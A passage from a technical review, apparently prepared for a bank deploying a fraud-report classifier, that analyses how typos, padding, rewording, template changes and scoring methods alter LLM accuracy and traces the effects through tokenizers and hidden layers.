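| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

Qwen2 7B Instruct had the best clean accuracy of all the models but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its close relative Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend Qwen2.5 for input with many typos. That advice is doubtful because Qwen2.5 was less accurate to begin with. With typos, the two models are one point apart (last column), which is well within the noise on 500 messages, and without typos Qwen2 leads by more than nine points. If the reported drops are right, Qwen2 remains the better choice for the bank until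 about 90% of messages contain typos of this severity.

The individual drops are also uncertain. If 5% of the labels flipped, a drop measured on 500 messages would have a standard error of 1 point, so Qwen2.5's true loss could plausibly be between zero and a little over 3 points. The ten-point gap between the two models is too large to be noise of that kind. But the typos came from a single random seed, and another seed might misspell different words. The requests average about seven words, so one misspelling can hide the only clue to the label. It is also unclear why none of the four typo drops is a multiple of 0.2 points, since two accuracies measured on the same 500 messages can differ only by such multiples.

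Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. Removing punctuation made almost no difference, with an average gain of 0.2 points. Converting the text to lower case changed accuracy by 0.0 points for all 28 models. Such a uniform result suggests that the text did not change, probably because the requests were already in lower case. The bank should not rely on this result for customers who write in capitals and would need to test such requests separately.

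### Padding, added context and rearranged templates

Llama 3.1 8B loses more than twice as much accuracy when a question has five quotation marks at each end as when half its words have typos. Qwen3 8B loses 16.5 points with the quotation marks and none with the same number of spaces, whereas Qwen3 32B loses about 5 points with either. No obvious rule about the text would predict this pattern.

Llama's accuracy with quotation marks was 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. Many of its replies therefore probably contained no readable answer, and the bank would pass those to a person.

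Customers rarely type rows of quotation marks, but software that transfers messages between systems may well add them. The bank can test for this and remove the marks. Neither commercial model lost more than 2 points to any kind of padding.

When the prompt included a persona, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.8 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3. The other open-weight models lost about a point or less. Worked examples in the prompt did not reliably protect against any of these changes. With examples, Qwen3 8B's loss from quotation marks rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points, and Qwen3 32B's loss from typos rose from 7.5 to 18.3. Llama 3.3 70B's losses from both changes fell slightly.

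Bogavelli and colleagues tested rearranged templates on tasks closer to a company's own work. Starting from 420 invented IT problems, they had 11 models summarize support cases and chats, answer questions from documents, and fill in form fields. Their 100-point score measures consistency, so a change that improves an answer lowers the score as much as one that makes the answer worse.

| Kind of change | Average score | Below repeated identical prompts |
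|---|---|---|
| General (spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals, paraphrase, tone) | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Output format | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input and output in different languages | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Whole prompt in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the template's parts | 76.3 | 18.0 |

Reordering the template reduced accuracy more than any change a customer could make in English, so the bank should rerun the whole test after every template edit, even one that looks minor.

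Average scores don't show that a model can fail completely in a particular output format. Ministral 3 8B, one of the most consistent models overall, scored 92.0 when the prompt asked for JSON and 58.0 when it asked for YAML, another common format for structured data. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML. A one-word answer avoids these problems, but a bank that wanted a label and a reason in one structured reply would have to test that exact format.

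Single runs can also mislead. GPT OSS 120B averaged 73.0 on reordered templates across five runs of the same test, with a standard deviation of 20.9, so a single run might have scored far above or below that average.

### Reworded and non-native English

Paraphrasing did little harm to the accuracy of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested. Qwen3 4B lost the most, 1.2 points, and both Llama 3.1 models improved. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model's rewording may be tidier than the original, so customers' own rewordings could be harder for the models to handle.

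The results for non-native English show the opposite pattern. Liu and colleagues used a program to rewrite questions as a beginner might phrase them, with grammatical patterns typical of speakers of eight languages. Averaged over the eight, accuracy on MMLU fell by 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 16.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 15.3 for GPT-5.2. These losses are two to three times as large as those from the heaviest typos. Accuracy fell least on questions in the style of French speakers and most on those in the styles of Arabic and Spanish speakers.

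That appears to conflict with *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, which found that phrasing typical of second-language speakers did no significant damage. The results may differ because the translation study altered instructions for a familiar task, while Liu and colleagues altered exam questions, in which every word can matter. Liu and colleagues also simulated only the lowest level of English, and some of their rewritten questions may have lost information needed for the answer, since even a model as strong as GPT-5.2 lost 15 points. Models would probably lose much less accuracy on fraud reports from customers who speak fluent but non-native English, but only testing on real reports can confirm this.

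Medical studies provide weaker evidence. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used 100 medical exam questions for each kind of change, replacing terms with synonyms (such as "fever" with "pyrexia") or altering the sentence structure. Llama 3's rate of valid responses fell from 99.4% to 96.2% with synonyms and 94.8% with new sentence structures. BioLlama3, which is adapted to medical text, fell from 99.1% to 96.1% and 93.3%, so the adaptation did not visibly protect it. These figures appear to be response rates, although the paper's conclusion calls figures of this kind accuracy, and a valid response can still name the wrong disease.

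Alkaeed also summarizes RAmBLA, an earlier medical benchmark. In it, distracting sentences lowered the performance of Llama 2 7B by 20% and of a Mistral model by 38%, while most models handled paraphrases well. Both models are old, but the result is still a useful warning for the bank because customers often tell a long story before they mention the payment.

### Several changes at once

Real messages may contain several of these changes together. Romanou and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3 8B, on MMLU questions with pairs of changes applied. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and the worst lowered it by about 45 points. In hardly any pairs did the changes cancel each other out. The order also mattered because, for example, adding typos before a paraphrase produces a different text from adding them after it.

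Liu and colleagues tested non-native English and typos together on all four of their models. The table gives accuracy on MMLU at the highest typo rate, with the non-native results averaged over the eight languages.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Non-native | Both | Sum of separate drops | Combined drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
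| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 27.0 |

For the first three models, the bank could have predicted the combined drop to within 2 points by adding the separate drops. Llama 3 8B seems to be an exception, because its combined drop is nearly 13 points smaller than the sum. Its doubtful clean score could account for the whole gap, since that score enters the sum twice and the combined drop once. If the true clean score were 10 points lower, the gap would shrink to less than 3 points. Liu and colleagues also report a large interaction for GPT-5.2, about 11 points on average, but the interaction calculated from their published accuracies is less than 1 point at every typo rate.

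Adding the separate drops therefore seems to give a reasonable first estimate of the combined drop for these two changes on multiple-choice questions. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the combination lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by more than that sum. The bank can easily check its own case by adding typos to messages that already contain another change.

### What happens to rankings

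A bank usually reads a benchmark to decide which model to use, so it matters whether perturbations change the models' ranking. Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models and found that a single perturbation changed their ranking on a benchmark in 63% of cases.

That figure includes every swap in rank, even between nearly equal models such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, whose average clean accuracies differ by less than 2 points. The rank correlation is more informative. It equals 1 when two rankings match, and with six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation with the clean ranking was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos, so those changes mostly reordered models that were close together. For padding with new lines it was 0.63, slightly lower than if the best model had dropped to fourth place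 and the next three had each moved up one.

The variance shares are harder to use because they depend on accuracy as well as stability. Perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Harsher perturbations would raise all of these shares. Still, for a typical open-weight model, the form of a question affected correctness about as much as the choice of question did.

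### What size, tuning and task type predict

Within a family, the larger model usually loses less accuracy. Llama 3.1's average loss in the first table falls from 11.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 5.7 at 70 billion, and the Qwen models' losses from typos fall steadily with size. Bogavelli and colleagues saw the same tendency. Gemma 3 scored 75.9 at 4 billion parameters and 79.5 at 12 billion, and GPT OSS scored 82.0 at 20 billion and 87.3 at 120 billion, although the smaller GPT OSS model's score varied between runs by about as much as the difference between the two sizes.

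Across model families, size predicts little about how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen3 4B loses less on average than Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, Ministral 3 8B scored 89.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5, the lowest of the 11 models. Ministral's 2.1-point lead over GPT OSS 120B, which they also emphasize, is weaker evidence. The gap is smaller than the variation between GPT OSS's runs, and Ministral was more consistent even when the prompt did not change. Relative to their own scores on repeated prompts, the two models lost about the same amount to general changes, 5.8 and 5.3 points.

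A good result on one kind of change also does not carry over to another. Romanou and colleagues ran a shorter test on three more small models. One was an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, apparently from the same Ministral 3 series. Of the 11 models compared on those three benchmarks, it lost the least accuracy from word-level changes (2.8 points) and the most from padding (17.7 points).

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In every matched pair that Ganesh and colleagues compared, the tuned version was 1.2 to 9.5 points more accurate over their full set of tests. That result is for clean text, so it doesn't establish that tuned models lose less accuracy to typos. It also doesn't hold on the voice-assistant requests they used to test typos, where the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were less accurate than the untuned ones.

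Training a model to write out its reasoning can reduce its accuracy in a system that expects a short answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points, the largest loss that Ganesh and colleagues single out. Like the smaller version of the model, which scored zero on one test set, it may have used all 20 of its allotted tokens on reasoning whenever a misspelling prompted it to start.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to make models only slightly more robust. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, on questions with typos, deleted small words or extra spaces. This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or by about 15%. The reduction was statistically significant, but with more than 80,000 questions even a tiny one would be. Reasoning also raised accuracy on clean questions by 1 point, which is more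 than the 0.41 points it took off the drop. They ran this experiment on only one commercial model, so small open-weight models might gain more or less.

The type of task matters more than any of these properties of the model. At the highest typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points on MMLU but 25.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The typos in IFEval fall on those instructions. The instructions in the bank's system are in the template, where nobody makes typing errors, so the MMLU result is probably the better guide.

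Accuracy losses can be extreme when models write code. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. A system that answers only "yes" or "no" cannot make this mistake. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 44.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5, so a model that loses less accuracy than another on one task may lose more on the next.

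The newest open-weight models in these studies, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 3, date from late 2025, and many are older. The figures do not cover open-weight models released in 2026, and extrapolating to them would be risky because even similar models can differ. A persona lowers accuracy by 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by only 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same size and developer.

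## How much of the measured loss comes from the test itself?

A test can mark a correct answer wrong because of the answer's form, and changing the prompt can make this more or less common. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors cause much of the prompt sensitivity other researchers have reported. They tested seven models, four of them open-weight, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they replaced rigid scoring with a more tolerant method, most of the variation between templates disappeared.

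### How rigid scoring loses correct answers

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method was likelihood scoring, which ignores the model's written reply. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable option as the answer. One of the 12 templates includes an instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction assigns nearly all the probability to "I". The options are then ranked by their shares of the tiny remainder, and the top-ranked option may not be the one the model would go on to name.

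*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this error and a second one, in which the reply happens to begin with a valid label. For example, the evaluator would count "A close reading favours option C" as a vote for A.

String matching can fail even when the evaluator reads the reply. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rigid score was the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years", the reply "Fifty years" scores 0.5 out of 1.

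For the tolerant method, Hua and colleagues gave a judge model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer. The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing would score about 25%, so the worst template's score was no evidence of the model's knowledge. With the judge, average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

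(The paper also says that Gemma's judged accuracy varied by 17 points. That can't be right, because 12 scores with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

The effect also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points when the judge model scored its answers. A judge model isn't essential, because on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96. This is encouraging for the bank, whose system needs a program to read the answers.

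### Flips behind a stable average

Hua and colleagues make a good case that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity. They also conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct, and their own data don't support that. For each benchmark, three students rated one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. This table gives the results by majority vote:

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Fleiss' κ | Prompt share |
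|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |

Across all six benchmarks, the model answered 27% of questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with nearly half of the questions.

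Fleiss' κ measures how far the 12 results for each question agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For right-or-wrong results under m templates, it also determines the prompt share of the variance:

prompt share = (1 − κ)(m − 1)/m

The last column shows the results of this formula. The shares of 19% to 30% are well below the half that Romanou and colleagues found for most open-weight models under a wider set of changes, but far from zero, and rigid scoring did not produce them. Some of the NarrativeQA figure is probably rating error, because the students often disagreed on that dataset (κ = 0.69), though they almost never disagreed on ARC-Challenge.

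Accuracy on ARC-Challenge can stay nearly constant while the answers to 14% of questions change, because flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right. With an accuracy of 90% and a prompt share of 22%, independent flips on 1,000 questions would give accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between templates, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. The small standard deviation therefore shows that no template was much better than another, but it doesn't show that individual answers were stable. The bank can use this result when choosing a template, but a later edit could still change the labels of particular messages.

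The rankings were also less stable on other benchmarks than on ARC-Challenge. For the same four open-weight models, the judged rank correlation was 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. For a bank choosing among open-weight models, 0.50 is the relevant figure for GPQA Diamond, because the paper's main figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, which probably scored well above the others and so kept their ranks.

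### Does the criticism apply to typos and padding?

Hua and colleagues changed only the templates, so their results don't show that losses from misspelled or badly scanned messages come from the test itself. Their results are consistent with *Brittlebench*, where rewording also did little harm.

Some sensitivity to spelling remains even when the scoring is tolerant. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) used temperature 0 and converted all replies to a common set of labels before comparing them. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 94% of the variants with small spelling mistakes led to the question's most common answer. The figure was also 94% for paraphrases, but 87% for changes of format.

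The score fell to 49% when the order of the answer options changed, but this may overstate the loss. If a test compares letters instead of the options they stand for, a model that always picks the same option will appear to change its answer whenever that option's letter changes.

The criticism probably applies best to padding, as Llama 3.1 8B's below-chance score with quotation marks suggested. Romanou and colleagues let the models reason freely but scored only the letter they placed inside an answer tag. With worked examples in the prompt, the quotation marks lowered Llama's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most 43% of its replies were readable.

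The losses from word-level changes are harder to attribute to the test itself. In their experiment with step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions where they could not extract an answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 still lost 2.79 points when it answered without such reasoning.

### Changed questions, judge errors and selected tasks

A perturbation can also remove information that the model needs, and a wrong answer is then not evidence of weak robustness. *Brittlebench* used GPT-5 to look for such cases, and it found five among 2,400 questions. Three experts labelled a smaller sample covering the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted small words, joined words and split words), with 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and change. They agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

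Even with that agreement, some of the measured loss could come from unanswerable questions. If the judge approved nearly all of the shared questions, as it did in the full sample, the experts must have rejected about 6% of them. For a model like Qwen3 8B, which answers 78.5% of clean questions correctly, having to guess on 6% of questions would lower accuracy by about 3 points. It lost 8.5 points to typos and 5.9 to deleted words, so unanswerable questions could account for a substantial part of these losses but not all. The experts may also have been too strict. Joining words did not lower Qwen3 8B's accuracy, so few of the questions with joined words can have become unanswerable.

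The bank can check its altered messages by asking people to label them without seeing the originals. If people can't recover the original label, the message no longer contains the answer, and the bank should count it separately.

Judge errors can hide a real loss as well as create a false one. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of answers. A true drop of 10 points is then measured as 9 points, and two correct answers to the same question get different verdicts 9.5% of the time. Hua and colleagues' judge made few errors on multiple-choice answers, where it agreed with the students at a κ of at least 0.98, but on NarrativeQA κ was only 0.67.

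Judges are less reliable when they don't have the correct answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models two wordings of the same instruction and repeated each wording to measure random variation. When the judges had to say whether a statement was true, rewording lowered their agreement with themselves by 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. When they rated how coherent a summary was, the difference was 18.1 points. The judge used by Hua and colleagues only had to compare a reply with a known answer, so these results don't refute theirs, but they are a good reason to supply that answer. Even with the answer supplied, the judge's own output may be unreadable. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 verdicts were unreadable, including 23% of those from the smallest model.

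The choice of tasks can also exaggerate losses. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy only on tasks where perturbations lowered performance by more than 1% and where clean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label) was at least 70%. This selection is reasonable because a study of a remedy needs losses to repair, but the average loss on such tasks overstates the loss on tasks in general.

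Selection also favours tasks that did badly by chance. If a perturbation has no effect on a task and the measured drop has a standard error of 1 point, the drop will still exceed 1 point 16% of the time. The average measured drop in those cases is 1.5 points, and it will tend to vanish on a second test even without a remedy. A fair study therefore measures the loss again on new examples after selecting the tasks.

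### When a program reads the answer

In a narrow deployment, an answer that the software can't read is a failure. If the model replies "This looks like fraud to me", a judge would mark it correct, but the bank's program finds neither "yes" nor "no" and can't send the message to the right queue. Hua and colleagues study what the model knows, but the bank needs to measure how its whole system behaves.

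Still, format failures differ from wrong decisions in their consequences and in how they can be fixed. If the program sends an unreadable reply to a person, rather than treating everything other than "yes" as "no", the failure takes up a few minutes of that person's time, while a wrong "no" can leave a fraud report waiting for days. Improving the program that reads the answers is often enough to fix a format failure.

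*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the share of replies its original program could not read rose from 19.5% with no worked examples in the prompt to 76% with five. For Llama 3.3 70B, these failures lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) by about 0.53, roughly twice the genuine loss of 0.27. An improved program could not read about 2% of replies when the prompt had many examples.

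In other cases, format failures explain little. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 documents into 16 categories with three different prompts. Mistral 7B gave unreadable replies for 2,771 documents, and gpt-oss-20b for nine. Excluding the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about 3 points with every prompt. The prompts still ranked in the same order, and the gap between the first two widened from 2.4 to 2.9 points, so Mistral's sensitivity to the prompt came from how it classified the documents rather than how it formatted its replies.

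### Counting the two kinds of failure

Suppose the bank tests the same 1,000 messages with and without typos:

| Outcome | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 940 | 900 |
| Wrong label | 50 | 30 |
| Unreadable | 10 | 70 |

The same replies can make typos appear harmful or helpful, depending on how the bank scores the unreadable ones. If it counts them as wrong, accuracy falls by 4 points. If it excludes them, as *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does, accuracy rises by 1.8 points, from 94.9% to 96.8%. If it replaces each one with a random label, as *ABCD* (2026) does, accuracy falls by 1 point.

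Excluding unreadable replies can make the remaining test easier, because they are often more common on hard items. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave no unreadable replies on ARC-Challenge but 6.2% on GPQA. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* argues that unreadable replies, such as contradictory answers and endless repetition, reflect genuine problems with the model. The paper uses this argument to defend exclusion, but it gives a deployer a reason to count them.

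The bank can avoid choosing a convention by reporting all three outcomes. Because they add up to 100%, the accuracy drop splits exactly:

accuracy drop = increase in wrong labels + increase in unreadable replies

In the example, this is −2 + 6 = 4 points. Typos reduced the number of wrong labels but gave people 60 more messages to read per 1,000. At a minute each, that is an extra hour of work.

To find out why its program can't read some replies, the bank should save every reply and have a person sort the ones the program rejects. *Promptception* (2025) used a similar two-stage method, first applying a strict pattern and then using a second model to read whatever the pattern missed. It helps to separate clear answers in an unexpected form from refusals and replies with no answer, because only the clear answers call for a better program. The bank can develop that program on other messages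 and then run it on the saved replies without calling the model again.

The bank also needs to check a sample of the replies that the program accepted. A program that looks for "yes" anywhere in a reply would count "I cannot answer yes or no" as a report of fraud, and the count of unreadable replies would not include this error. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found a false-positive rate of 0.9% in a manual check of 500 replies.

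With open weights, the bank can also compare the logits for "yes" and "no" on every message, including those with unreadable replies. This measures only the model's decisions, and forcing the model to output one of the two labels would give the same answers. The method is reliable only if the model normally starts its reply with the label. Otherwise, as in likelihood scoring, the bank would be comparing two small probabilities that have little to do with what the model would have written.

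## Why does a small change in the text alter the answer?

Some loss of accuracy remains even when the scoring is fair. It starts at the tokenizer, where one wrong letter can turn a familiar word into two or three unrelated fragments. These fragments change the values that the model computes, and the answer changes if this lowers the margin below zero. Researchers have studied each step, but only some of their experiments show a cause by altering one component and observing the effect. The others show only correlations.

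### What a typo does to the tokens

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. With one extra letter it becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age.

The effect of a typo depends partly on the text used to build the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages that often contain "teh" may well have a token for it.

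Tokenizers can split correctly spelled words too. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", split into "O", "str", "ich" and "es", and reports that models generally do better when no word in the input is split. This is only a correlation. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway.

Spaces matter because many tokenizers store a word with a space before it and the same word without one as different tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that models often fail to treat such pairs as equivalent. This may partly explain why extra spaces hurt the Llama models in *Brittlebench*, although they hurt the Qwen models far less.

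The best causal evidence comes from Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, mix of data, training budget and starting values, but different tokenizers. Two unusual designs were substantially more robust than the standard ones. ByT5 treats every byte (in English, every letter) as a token, so a wrong letter changes only one token. TokenMonster looks ahead in the text before making each cut. More training text can't explain ByT5's advantage, because its model was trained on about 100 gigabytes, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer was trained on 471. The bank can't swap the tokenizer of a finished model, but this experiment helps to explain why two models of the same size can react differently to the same typo.

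### How the model recovers a misspelled word

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately.

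Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether these layers put broken words back together. They cut words that are normally one token into two to five pieces, and checked whether the last piece's hidden state came to resemble the whole word's token more than any other token. In Llama 2 7B, this happened for over 80% of words at around layer 15, and for 93% in at least one layer. When they broke the words with typos instead, the figures fell to about 40% and 66%.

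Their measurements suggest that the recovery begins in the first two layers, where the last piece draws heavily on the pieces before it. The feed-forward networks then add a representation of the whole word, which gradually takes over the hidden state. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found a matching pattern in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the early layers of both models, information about the separate tokens disappears from the last position of a multi-token word.

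The gap between 80% and 40% also suggests that the wrong letters do more harm than the splitting. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) likewise reports that models are more sensitive to changed characters than to changed subword divisions.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether the model needs the recovered word to answer, which the evidence above does not show. They gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single characters, then subtracted from the hidden states the component that pointed towards each original word. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in the early layers but changed little when it began late. Part of this difference arises because a subtraction that begins early also continues through more layers. A second intervention, which avoids that problem,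 blocked attention between characters of the same word in only the first five layers and reduced the recovery of words.

| Model | Accuracy drop from single characters (points) | Highest share of words recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

The ranges cover four sets of questions. Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses far more accuracy, so the peak share of words recovered predicts accuracy loss poorly across models. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest too late to be useful. These experiments used no misspelled text, so they show that a mechanism exists that could repair typos, but not how often it does.

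Tsuji and colleagues tested how typos affect models' ability to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only definitions that each model answered correctly. One stray character in the most important word lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 2B, 93% for the 9B model and 95% for the 27B model. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons (single values inside the feed-forward networks) that responded most strongly to typos.

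Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy more on clean definitions than on misspelled ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons existed to repair typos. For the 2B model, accuracy fell by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones, and for the 9B model it fell by 7 and 3. Switching off random neurons did much less damage, so the selected neurons clearly matter, but apparently for reading in general. Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted.

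### Six kinds of change, followed through the network

When the model fails to recover a word, the error continues through later layers. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues followed six kinds of change through four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. They measured the outputs, the geometry of the hidden states and the behaviour of attention heads.

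They used two measures for the outputs. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that would need editing to turn one version into the other. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each next token, so a higher value means worse prediction. The smallest GPT-2 had an NLL of 3.92 on clean text.

| Change | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% |
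|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

Typo rates count characters and replacement rates count words, so the two are not directly comparable. Typos look far worse than replaced words at 5%, but changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words. The comparison also depends on the measure. At 30%, random tokens and random words change the generated text about equally, but random tokens raise NLL much more.

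To compare hidden states, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let a be a table of hidden states at one layer, with a row for each token position and a column for each number in the state, and let ã be the same table for the changed text. After subtracting each column's average, which the subscript c marks,

CKA = ‖a_cᵀ ã_c‖² / (‖a_cᵀ a_c‖ · ‖ã_cᵀ ã_c‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of states have the same arrangement, apart from rotation, uniform scaling or a common shift, and 0 if they have no linear relation. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation. Three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3 that change to 1, 3 and 2 would score 0.25.

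In that small example the values have only changed places, and a typo can have a similar effect. If it adds a token, every later token moves along one position, and CKA then compares each later state with that of a neighbouring token. Typos and random characters had the lowest CKA in GPT-2, but as Chan and colleagues point out, these scores mix real disruption with this misalignment. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens constant. CKA also does not detect a shift that is the same for every token, because subtracting the averages removes it.

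Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on changed text and restored one attention head's output to its clean value. Because this is an intervention, the resulting improvement shows that the head contributed to the damage. The improvement tended to be larger for copying heads, which strongly promote the token they attend to. The rank correlation between copying tendency and improvement was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. This is a correlation across heads, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that copying itself is the cause.

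Their cleanest experiment compares chosen replacement tokens with random ones. At randomly selected positions, a method called HotFlip uses the gradient (the rate at which the model's error changes with its inputs) to list 50 tokens likely to increase the error, tries them and keeps the most harmful. The control puts a random token in each of the same positions. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2's NLL rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with chosen ones. Some gap in NLL was inevitable, since HotFlip selects tokens for their effect on it. But output divergence, which HotFlip did not target, was also higher with chosen tokens (0.25) than with random ones (0.18). Both methods replaced the same number of tokens in the same positions, so the difference must have come from which tokens were inserted.

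That result held for all six models, and the gap in NLL at 5% stayed between 0.53 and 0.65 across a roughly twelvefold range of sizes. The direction of the effect probably carries over to larger models, though the amount may not. It is much less certain that the internal profiles apply to the bank's model. The CKA and attention results come from the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters and no instruction tuning, and the task was to continue Wikipedia text rather than to choose a label. An 8-billion-parameter model may repair many of the typos that disrupted GPT-2.

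### From an internal shift to a different score

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, published in April, connect the hidden state to the output with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point. Let h₀ be the hidden state for one prompt and h₁ the hidden state for another with the same meaning. For an answer y, to first order,

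log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

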